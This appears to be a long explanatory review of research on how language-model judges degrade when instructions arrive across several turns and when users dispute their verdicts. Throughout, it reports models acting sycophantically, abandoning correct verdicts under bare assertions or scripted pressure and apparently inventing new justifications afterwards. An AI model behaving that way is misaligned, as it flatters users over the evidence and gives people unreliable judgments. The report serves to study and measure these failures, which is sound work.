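In one version of the ball question, the user sends the rubric in three messages, and the model acknowledges the first two before giving a verdict. When it gives the verdict, the model has every rule in its context, as it would if the user had sent them all in one message. But on many tasks, models do much worse when the same information arrives in pieces. Most of the evidence comes from models writing code, database queries or summaries, so applying it to judges takes some care.

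### Cutting an instruction into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The first version of the paper appeared in May 2025, and it won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, according to *Lost in Conversation*, Microsoft's code page for the project.

One of their school mathematics problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add, one at a time, that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before the message about melting will give three hours.

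GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It could see all the pieces of the instruction and the conversation so far, and it revealed at most one piece per turn, lightly reworded to fit the conversation. If the tested model asked a question, the simulated user could reply with the matching piece. Nobody told the tested model that more information would follow. Software scored every attempted answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out. The model got credit for its best attempt, so it had several chances with the split instruction but only one with the full instruction.

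There were six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions each:

- writing a Python function
- writing a database query
- turning a request into calls to software tools ("actions")
- solving a mathematics problem
- writing a caption for a table
- summarising about 20 documents with citations

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer versions of all the best-known models have since been released. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition at temperature 1, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

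As a control, the researchers also sent all the pieces in a single message, as a list of bullet points. If cutting up and rewording the instruction had lost information, scores would fall here too. These are the average scores across models, out of 100, worked out from the published results for each model:

| Task | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
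| Code | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Actions | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Mathematics | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came one piece per turn. The average loss was 39% of the score with the full instruction, so a model that scored 90 would drop to about 55.

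With all the pieces in one message, models kept 95.1% of their full-instruction performance, so rewording can't explain most of the loss. It can still do some harm. On the code task, 6.5 of the 21.5 points lost were already lost with the single-message list. Laban and colleagues also discarded any instruction for which the list scored below 80% of the original in preliminary runs. That is a sensible way to remove badly split instructions, but it means the 95.1% doesn't show how much rewording would hurt in general.

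Splitting an instruction across turns seems to matter more than the number of pieces. Laban and colleagues split each of 31 complex instructions into between two and eight pieces. Both models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, had trouble even with two pieces.

### Best case and spread

An average of 55 could mean that a model always does a mediocre job or that it alternates between good and terrible ones. Laban and colleagues separate these possibilities with two more measures. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on one instruction, roughly what it achieves in its best runs. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the distance between good runs and bad ones. Here are ten invented scores for one instruction in each condition:

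| | Scores from lowest to highest | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 70, 70, 80, 85, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95, 95 | 86 | 95 | 25 |
| One piece per turn | 25, 25, 35, 40, 50, 55, 65, 70, 80, 80 | 52.5 | 80 | 55 |

In the example, the average falls by 39% and aptitude by 16%, while unreliability more than doubles. The real results across the 15 models were similar, with aptitude falling by about 16% and unreliability rising by 112%. When instructions were given one piece per turn, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points, and the gap was almost as wide for strong models as for weak ones.

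Four of the six tasks score each answer as either 100 or 0, so the same average can produce very different aptitude and unreliability scores. Suppose a model averages 60% on ten instructions. If it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each of the ten in six runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A drop from always right to right 60% of the time can therefore show up entirely as unreliability. The finding shows that failures were scattered over runs and that the same model could often solve the same instruction on another attempt, but not that the models' underlying abilities were almost intact.

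In the experiment with two to eight pieces, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with the whole instruction to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces makes no major difference. Their conclusion fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability levelled off after three pieces, better than it fits GPT-4o.

### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for explanations and found four patterns. The first is that models answer too early. On code and mathematics, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Every model showed this difference, but it's a correlation, and instructions whose missing details are easy to notice may also be easier to solve.

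Models also seem to build on their own wrong answers instead of starting again. Their attempts got longer as the conversation went on, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction given all at once. Even correct programs were 27% longer. This is consistent with models keeping code they wrote based on a guess and adding to it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this cause. They took finished conversations from the same benchmark, replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. Across five models and 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between full and split instructions averaged about 0.19, so removing the old replies closed only about a seventh of it.

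That small average combines large effects in both directions. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It raised scores on actions by 0.22 but lowered them on code by 0.13, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. Some of these changes would have happened on a plain rerun. Li, Li and colleagues compared neutral replies with an unedited rerun for 40 Qwen3-14B conversations in which splitting had lowered the score, and the neutral replies scored 0.36 higher. Old replies can thus do a lot of harm in a conversation that has already gone wrong, but they don't explain the whole drop.

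The evidence that models neglect middle turns comes only from the summary task, in which each turn brings new documents. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third.

Finally, longer replies go with lower scores. Laban and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, so differences in difficulty don't explain the pattern. On code, the runs with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest scored 42.5. Only the actions task showed the opposite pattern. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for. The causation could also run the other way, since a conversation that is going badly produces longer and longer drafts.

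### Recaps, repetition and other remedies

If models lose track of the pieces, repeating them should help. In the *recap* condition, the user sends one more message at the end, saying that the earlier solutions were wrong and listing every piece again. In the *snowball* condition, each message repeats all the pieces so far. These are the averages for the four tasks with right and wrong answers:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
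|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with a recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss. Its last user message contains every piece that the single-message list does, and the main difference is the conversation above it. Even so, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap than with the list, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. Once a model has gone wrong, then, stating the task completely isn't enough to fully restore its performance.

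Lowering the temperature didn't solve the problem either. When GPT-4o received the full instruction at once, going from temperature 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. But when it received one piece per turn, unreliability was still 29.7 with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at temperature 0. As the Thinking Machines essay explains, replies can vary even at temperature 0, and one different word in an early turn can change everything after it.

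Laban and colleagues also added a sentence to GPT-4o's system message warning that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. Its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score on the code task rose by almost 7 points, but its score on the actions task fell by 6.

They advise users to have the model consolidate everything they have asked for and take the result to a new conversation. Software can also condense the chat history in the background. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did this and narrowed the gap across 13 models, while removing up to 72% of the tokens in ten-turn conversations.

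Training may help more. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained small models to wait or ask when information was missing. They then trained each model to give the same final answer when instructions were split across turns as when they were listed in a single message. On the mathematics task, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of the original models' single-message performance. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models must already have had the ability. They had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the method has not yet been shown to work on large models.

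### Results for newer models

The team later repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's February 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. According to the report, the new figure compares split instructions with the single-message list, whereas the original 39% compared them with the full instruction. The original loss would have been about 36% if measured against the list. If the report's description is right, the improvement between the two generations was smaller than the reported 6 points.

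Li, Li and colleagues have the most recent results, from September 2026. The gap was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest on full instructions but did not have the smallest gap. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series, so these figures may not hold for the best current models.

The same problem appears when software looks up documents before the model answers. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), models performed worse over several turns with or without this retrieval. Splitting a question also changed which documents the software found, even when the meaning stayed the same.

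### Turns or ambiguity?

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They argue that models guess early because training rewarded it, since people usually prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions. But the guess fits an average user rather than the one in the conversation, and when that user adds another detail without objecting, the model treats this as approval of its guess.

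They put the argument as a formula:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. The first factor is how well the model carries out a task it has understood, and the second is how well it works out what the task is. Liu and colleagues argue that long conversations lower only the second factor, and that bigger models can't fix this because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

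Their remedy is to have a model rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request, guided by rules learned from a few failed conversations. A second model then answers the rewritten request. They tested this on the four tasks with right and wrong answers:

| Model | Full instruction | One piece per turn | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
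| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

When the pieces of the instruction came one per turn, GPT-5.2 lost almost half its score and did worse than the far weaker GPT-4o-mini. (The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's average for the full instruction, but the model's four task scores average 91.1.) Rewriting the request recovered about three fifths of the loss for each model. Liu and colleagues revealed the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing order can't have caused these drops.

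The controls contradict the claim about missing information. If a split conversation is still unsolved at its last turn, the user has revealed every piece of the instruction by then, and models given those pieces in one message do nearly as well as with the full instruction. Liu and colleagues did not run that control. Their remedy is also evidence against the claim, because the rewriting model could hardly reconstruct the request if the conversation didn't contain it. Training closed most of the gap for the small models in *Found in Conversation*, which should be impossible if missing information caused the gap.

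Another argument in the paper rests on a misreading of the original experiment, in which the models kept about 60% of their performance and lost about 40%. Liu and colleagues describe a nearly constant loss of about 60% across the models and take it as a sign that all of them share the same picture of the average user.

The rival reading is partly right, because the user's intent is ambiguous in the early turns and models then make guesses that lead to errors later. Laban and colleagues found that splitting a task into turns does little harm when nothing is ambiguous. They had the user send a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything it had received so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than when they received the whole document at once, since later sentences rarely require changes to the translation of earlier ones.

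*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of earlier turns. It puts up to seven requests on related topics before each of a set of ordinary requests from AlpacaEval. The final request is complete in itself, so the model doesn't have to guess what the user wants. GPT-4.1 then compares the model's answer at the end of the conversation with the same model's answer to the request alone. A win rate of 50% would mean the earlier turns made no difference.

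| Model | Win rate against its own single-turn answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

Most of the models did worse after a conversation, so ambiguity is not the only cause. But part of the difference may come from the set-up. An older version of GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, and a model may imitate their style. The verdicts also come from an LLM judge, which may favor longer or differently formatted answers, and this comparison did not correct for length.

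GPT-5.2 did about as well with earlier messages as without them when the last request was complete, but it lost nearly half its score when the instruction was split across turns. The tasks differ, but these results suggest that, at least for this model, most of the loss comes from having to combine the pieces after guessing at the whole instruction, and little comes from the mere presence of earlier messages.

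### Options offered one after another

Choosing between options is closer to judging than writing a program is. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, used multiple-choice questions from two sets of medical examinations, MedQA and MedMCQA, and from published clinical cases. In the ordinary version, the model saw all the options at once. In the conversation, it first chose between the right answer and one wrong one. As long as it chose correctly, the user kept offering another wrong option and asking whether it wanted to stick or switch, until the options ran out. Unlike a user disputing a verdict, this user never said that the model's choice was wrong.

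A single wrong choice ended the run, so a model that chose correctly 92% of the time at each of three steps would get through all three only 78% of the time. Across 17 models, accuracy fell by 14 to 17 points on average, depending on the question set. Guo and colleagues call this drop the *conversation tax*.

Three of the 17 models distort that average. The versions of Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters ended at about 13% on two of the question sets and about 6% on MedQA, with almost no difference between sizes. These scores are close to what flipping a coin at each step would give, which is 12.5% after three steps and 6.3% after four. The three models also switched to right and wrong suggestions at similar rates, near 50%. They were probably choosing by letter or position, or failing to handle the format, rather than yielding to conversational pressure. Without them, the average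 loss is 7 to 10 points.

The newest model, GPT-5.2, lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points of accuracy when tested in January 2026, compared with 5.5 to 16.8 points for GPT-4o.

Abstaining was harder. Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, so the model should have chosen "None of the above" and kept that answer as wrong options arrived. GPT-5.2 did so through the final turn on 69.5% of MedQA questions and about 49% of questions in the other two sets. GPT-4o did so on 41% of MedQA questions and 19% of the clinical cases. Guo and colleagues report that splitting the options across turns lowered abstention by about 32 to 37 points on average, but their table gives the same single-message figures for abstention as for accuracy, so the size of those drops is doubtful. The final rates are still low enough to be worrying on their own.

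Guo and colleagues also checked whether models could recognise the right answer when it was offered in a later turn. After correctly rejecting one wrong option, GPT-5.2 switched to the right answer 93% of the time on MedQA and to another wrong one 4% of the time. On the clinical cases, GPT-4o switched to the right answer in 94% of runs but also to a wrong one in 53%, so its high rate of accepting right answers is weak evidence that it recognised them.

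A judge can face the same situation when it picks the best of several answers. If a researcher shows it two answers, then adds a third and asks whether to change the choice, the result may depend on the order of the answers. If none of the answers is acceptable, the clinical results suggest that the judge may eventually choose one anyway.

### A judge that gets its rubric in pieces

None of these studies compared a judge's verdicts when the rubric, answer and reference came in separate messages with its verdicts when they came in one. In the closest evidence from research on judging, Zheng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 had trouble finding the right earlier reply when they split a conversation across two judge prompts. Any estimate of how much a split rubric harms a judge therefore has to come from other tasks, and is rough.

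Laban and colleagues expect the largest losses on tasks where the model has to produce new content, the instruction has at least three parts, and each part can change the whole solution. Grading with a rubric has the last two properties. In the ball question, for example, any of the three rules can change the verdict. But a verdict is a single word, so a judge has no long draft to patch. It can replace "incorrect" with "correct", and nothing remains of the earlier answer except perhaps the reasons it gave. The drop is therefore likely to be smaller than 33% or 39%, though probably not zero.

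The order of the messages should matter too. In the ball question, the student's answer comes last, so the model can't grade it before it has all the rules. If the user had sent the answer first, the model might have failed it immediately for the missing unit, and that verdict would have been in its context when it read each new rule.

Even when the answer comes last, the model's acknowledgements of earlier messages can introduce errors. For example, it might reply to the first message, "Understood, the answer must be 9.8 or 10 m/s²," adding a unit that the rule doesn't require. If the user later writes that a missing unit doesn't matter, the context will contain two conflicting versions of the standard, one written by the model.

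Limiting the model to a bare "Acknowledged" would prevent this, but it may not be enough. When Li, Li and colleagues made roughly this change to finished conversations, most of the loss remained on average. Some of their user messages may have made less sense afterwards because they were responses to the removed replies, a problem that a rubric written in advance wouldn't have.

If splitting the rubric makes a judge less accurate, repeating the judgment will help only if the extra errors vary between runs. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. If every answer has the same 15% chance of a wrong verdict in each run, two runs will disagree on about 26% of answers instead of 10%, and a majority of three runs will bring accuracy back to about 94%. If the judge instead overlooks the same rule every time, its verdicts will be as consistent as before, and repeating them won't help. The results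 on aptitude and unreliability suggest that the errors would vary between runs, but they come from other tasks.

Testing the effect of splitting a prompt across turns would take little work. A researcher could have the judge grade a few hundred human-graded answers in three formats: the whole prompt in one message, the same text in separate messages with fixed acknowledgements, and the same separate messages with the judge writing its own replies in between. Rerunning the single-message version would show how many verdicts change even when the format stays the same. Until someone has tested the judge in question, it is safer to put the rubric, the reference and the answer in one message. A grading program usually has all three before it starts, so this takes no extra work. A person who has built up the standard over a long chat can write out the final rubric and start a new conversation with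 it.

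## Disputing a verdict in a follow-up turn

In the ball question, a good judge keeps its verdict when the user wrongly objects that a stopped ball can't be accelerating, but changes it when the user points out that a missing unit doesn't matter. A flip rate counts harmful and helpful changes alike, so it can't measure how well a judge handles objections.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user beyond what the evidence supports. To measure it in a judge, researchers need to know both how often the judge abandons right verdicts and how often it corrects wrong ones when a user disputes them. A judge that never changes a verdict scores zero on both, so it isn't sycophantic, but users can't get it to correct its mistakes either.

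Who is objecting can also matter. A teacher who writes only "that's wrong" about a point of physics has given no argument. But the teacher can settle whether an answer needs a unit, because the teacher sets the rubric. A judge usually can't check who wrote a message, though, so a student could make the same claim.

### The "Are you sure?" experiments

The early experiments tested models answering questions, not judging answers. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, accuracy fell by 5% to 25% after the user asked "Are you sure?", which gives no reason to change an answer, according to *Jagged Judges* (2026). Sharma and colleagues, also in 2023, linked this behaviour to training. According to *PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, people were about 6% more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs, and further training on such preferences strengthened the tendency to agree.

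SycEval (2025), a later study that Çelebi and colleagues also describe, separated corrections from changes that made a right answer wrong. Models changed their answers after objections in about 58% of cases, but most of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one.

### The same argument as a rebuttal and side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked why models give in so easily when challenged in conversation, even though they are fairly good at comparing conflicting answers. They took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets covering everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek answered the questions and explained their reasoning. Kim and Khashabi then collected about 3,570 cases in which another model had given a different answer. The first model was right in about half of these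 cases, and the other model was right in the rest.

The first model then met the other answer in one of two settings. In the side-by-side version, a new prompt contained the question and both answers with their reasoning, and the model had to choose the correct one. In the rebuttal version, the original conversation continued, and the user sent the other model's reasoning for the first model to assess. Other versions shortened the reasoning or used more casual wording. The table shows averages across the eight models:

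| How the model met the other answer | Accepted it | Accepted it when first right | Accepted it when first wrong | Net correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| Rebuttal with half the reasoning | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Rebuttal with only the answer, formal wording | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
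| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| Short remark on where the two arguments diverge | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% | 20.8 |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

The *net correction rate* is the rate at which the model accepts a rebuttal when its first answer was wrong minus the rate when its first answer was right, calculated before rounding. Kim and Khashabi describe the 24.6 points as a gain in accuracy, but about half of the first answers were right, so accuracy rose by about 12 points. For the full rebuttal, it rose by about 11 points. Across all six kinds of rebuttal, accuracy rose from about 48% to between 55% and 62%, depending on the question set.

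Seven of the eight models accepted the same argument more often when it came as a rebuttal than when the two answers were presented side by side. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 86.0% against 56.5%, and small enough to be chance for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4o mini was the exception, accepting the argument 37.6% of the time as a rebuttal and 46.1% side by side. The order of the answers may have contributed, since the paper doesn't mention swapping them and GPT-4o mini was very sensitive to order in Norman and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench.

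The side-by-side prompt also told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering, whereas the rebuttal prompt told it to reply with only the letter of its answer. Some of the 12.5-point difference in acceptance may therefore come from the chance to write out an analysis. Requesting the same analysis in both prompts would make the comparison cleaner.

A bare assertion was by far the most persuasive way to dispute a verdict. Models accepted "The answer should be C" 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the formal version that gives only an answer, even though the assertion contains no more information. The formal version included an instruction to weigh the new answer against the earlier analysis. The bare assertion sounds like a correction from someone who has the answer key, and models mostly treated it as one, whether it was right or wrong.

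The content of the argument mattered too. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements, giving each side a score out of 25. On average, the rebuttal's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher when a model had accepted the full rebuttal, and the model's own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher when it had kept its answer. All eight models were also more likely to change wrong answers than right ones in every condition, so their changes were not random, even though they were too easy to persuade. All the best-known models in the study now have successors.

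### Newer judges under repeated pressure

*Jagged Judges*, which researchers at Meta published in August 2026, tested nine models as judges: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. The models judged material from six datasets on safety, toxic language, the detection of AI-written text, and replies to political questions. Each task had a yes-or-no version and a 1–5 version, for a total of 14 judging tasks.

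The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict without any pressure. They then made changes that should not matter: repeating the prompt, adding an irrelevant random string, or swapping the order of two arguments. Next, the user raised scripted objections, ranging from mild doubt to claims that other reviewers disagreed, and repeated them for up to ten turns. Finally, a second model wrote new objections in response to the judge's replies. On the 1–5 scale, a verdict counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

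The trivial changes altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The paper gives a range of 25% to 71% for scripted pushback and 62% to 91% for the persuading models, but both ranges need some explanation. The first matches the averages for the strongest scripted objection on yes-or-no tasks. Milder scripted objections altered between 2% and 47% of verdicts, depending on the task and scale. The second counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded. The same paper's turn-by-turn figures are lower:

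| Kind of pressure | Yes or no, turn 1 | Yes or no, turn 10 | 1–5 scale, turn 1 | 1–5 scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Strongest scripted objection | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Persuading model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Yes-or-no verdicts usually changed at once or not at all, while scores on the 1–5 scale drifted over several turns. Part of this difference comes from the study's threshold for counting a change. A judge that moves from 4 to 3 has become less sure, but the study doesn't count that move, and the judge may not drop to 2 until a few turns later. Someone who rejects every answer scored below 4 would already reject the answer at 3.

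Yes-or-no verdicts moved more often towards the stricter label, such as "unsafe", while scores on the 1–5 scale moved more often towards the lenient end. The yes-or-no result comes largely from the political tasks, where about 86% of changes were towards the stricter label. On two of the other datasets, the changes split about evenly. A judge that starts with "safe" can only switch to "unsafe", so the direction also depends on how many items started with each label.

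On the five of six datasets with ground-truth labels, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the right verdict, as did 70% of those under pressure from a persuading model. Accuracy showed a statistically significant improvement in three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure. The paper concludes that challenging a judge lowered its accuracy in the other 57, but some of those may have shown no clear effect.

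A judge's consistency on identical or nearly identical prompts didn't predict whether it would keep its verdicts under pressure. Trivial prompt changes altered about 5% of GPT-5's verdicts and 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but a single scripted objection altered 32% of GPT-5's and only 7% of Gemini's. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine judges under trivial changes, which altered 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

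Reasoning may explain some of the differences between judges. The researchers left it on for both Gemini models and one version of Grok 4.1, and off for the OpenAI and Claude models. The three judges with reasoning were the steadiest, changing 19% to 21% of their verdicts on average across all the kinds of pressure. Grok 4.1 changed 19% with reasoning and 35% without. The study therefore doesn't show that Gemini is a steadier judge than GPT or Claude when all of them use reasoning.

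A model that resists false claims when answering questions may also still be an unsteady judge. Çelebi and colleagues added a false claim from a supposed expert to 1,302 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 adopted the false answer in only 4% of cases, compared with 80% for the much older GPT-4. Yet GPT-5 was the least steady judge in *Jagged Judges*, changing 58% of its verdicts on average. The multiple-choice questions had clearer answers than the judging tasks, and the false claim came before the model answered and without a supporting argument.

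The high rates in *Jagged Judges* come partly from the researchers' choice of borderline items. When they repeated one yes-or-no safety task with 100 unselected items, the share of verdicts changed by scripted objections fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, though the persuading models changed about as many as before. On one safety dataset, the strongest scripted objection changed 37% of yes-or-no verdicts where the original human annotators had disagreed and 27% where they had been unanimous. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would hold their verdicts better under the same pressure.

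### Disagreement among judges as a warning sign

Of the predictors tested, the size of the majority among the nine judges before any pressure best predicted which verdicts would change. Verdicts were less likely to change on an item where all nine agreed than on one where they split five to four. The average rank correlation between majority size and the rate of change was about −0.59, where −1 would mean that a larger majority always went with a lower rate of change. The average correlation was weaker for a judge's consistency across identical runs (0.42 in magnitude) and for its consistency after a change of order (0.37).

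This makes sense if judges split on items that are ambiguous or hard. Identical runs at temperature 0 rarely differ, so a researcher can't use them to tell apart the many items on which a judge always repeats its verdict. Asking nine models costs more than asking one model twice, but a researcher who already has verdicts from several judges can use their disagreements to decide which items a person should check. A large majority makes a verdict more stable, but the judges may all have made the same mistake.

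Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found a similar pattern with only two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Objections changed 43% of verdicts on the 83 pairs of answers where the two judges had initially agreed, and 75% on the 17 pairs where they had not.

### When changed verdicts do more harm than good

Objections increased accuracy in Kim and Khashabi's experiment but usually lowered it in *Jagged Judges*. Simple arithmetic, which neither paper contains, can explain how the same behaviour leads to both results.

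Let p be the share of first verdicts that are right. Objections cost the judge p × (flip rate when right) and gain it (1 − p) × (flip rate when wrong). They do net harm when

p × (flip rate when right) > (1 − p) × (flip rate when wrong)

The two sides are equal at the break-even point:

p = (flip rate when wrong) / (flip rate when right + flip rate when wrong)

With Kim and Khashabi's averages for the full rebuttal, this is 0.664 / (0.452 + 0.664), or about 59.5%. The next table applies the same two flip rates to 100 verdicts from judges of different accuracy, if the user disputes every verdict:

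| Right at first | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.6 | 33.2 | 60.6 |
| 59.5 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 59.5 |
| 70 | 31.6 | 19.9 | 58.3 |
| 90 | 40.7 | 6.6 | 56.0 |

The same behaviour therefore helps a weak judge and harms a strong one. Kim and Khashabi chose their cases so that about half of the first answers were right, which is below the break-even point. The last column barely changes because the objections erase almost all the information in the first verdicts. With these flip rates, a judge that was right 90% of the time ends up slightly less accurate than one that was right half the time.

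Dutta and Moharir's experiment, reported in June 2026, provides a check on the formula with real judgments. The two GPT-4o judges, now several generations old, agreed with the human preference on 68% of labelled pairs. The user then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected. The judges abandoned 45% of their right verdicts and corrected 54% of their wrong ones, which gives a break-even point of 54.5%. Since the judges' 68% agreement is above that point, the objections should do net harm. The formula also implies that 64% of the changes moved away from the human preference, which is the share the paper reports.

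The formula also shows that a judge can have some ability to tell good objections from bad and still lose accuracy overall. The 56% to 63% share of harmful changes in *Jagged Judges* therefore doesn't rule out that ability. If a judge changed right and wrong verdicts equally often, the share of harmful changes would equal its initial accuracy. But if a judge is right 75% of the time at first and 60% of its changes are harmful, it is changing right verdicts only half as often as wrong ones.

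If a judge is right 90% of the time, objections lower its accuracy unless wrong verdicts are at least nine times as likely to change as right ones. The highest ratio in any of Kim and Khashabi's tests was 4.4, for DeepSeek V3 when the user gave only an answer, in formal wording. Even in the side-by-side comparison, the best condition on average, objections would lower the accuracy of any judge that is right more than about 64% of the time.

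The two studies also differ in ways other than initial accuracy. Kim and Khashabi used multiple-choice questions with one right answer, and their counterarguments were other models' sincere attempts to answer. In *Jagged Judges*, models wrote arguments for whichever verdict the judge had rejected, and the items were borderline cases whose labels people might dispute. Its judges were also newer and often faced ten objections instead of one. The arithmetic shows that the results are compatible, but the flip rates from one study can't be assumed to apply to the other.

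### Objections that work whatever they support

In Dutta and Moharir's two controls, repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and asking the judge in neutral terms to reconsider changed none. Objections that favoured the rejected answer changed 49%, so continuing the conversation does not by itself explain the changes.

In a second version, the researchers chose which answer the user would support without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the time the user supported the answer the judge had already picked. The objections still changed 19.4% of verdicts, but the share of verdicts matching the user's choice was 49.4%, close to the 51.3% after neutral reconsideration. About half of the changes must therefore have gone against the user's answer. The judges seem to have reacted more to the suggestion that they had made a mistake than to the argument for a particular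 answer.

The judges' stated confidence did not help identify weak verdicts, because it was always between 70 and 100 out of 100, even for verdicts that later changed. When a judge changed its verdict, the new explanation usually had little in common with the old one. Dutta and Moharir interpret this as the judge inventing reasons after reaching a verdict, although a genuine correction could also require a new explanation.

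### Is the statement true, or is the speaker right?

A judge may also have to assess a disagreement it isn't part of, for example by deciding whether someone in a conversation is right. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) compared two ways of asking about the same fact, using 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the first, the judge decided whether a statement was correct, such as one that gave "yes" as the correct answer to a question about whether the 1969 moon landing really happened. In the second, one speaker asked the question, another answered it, and the judge decided whether the second speaker was correct.

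| Judge | True statement accepted | Correct speaker accepted | False statement rejected | Incorrect speaker rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% | 75.1% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% | 75.4% | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% | 37.0% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 25.7% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

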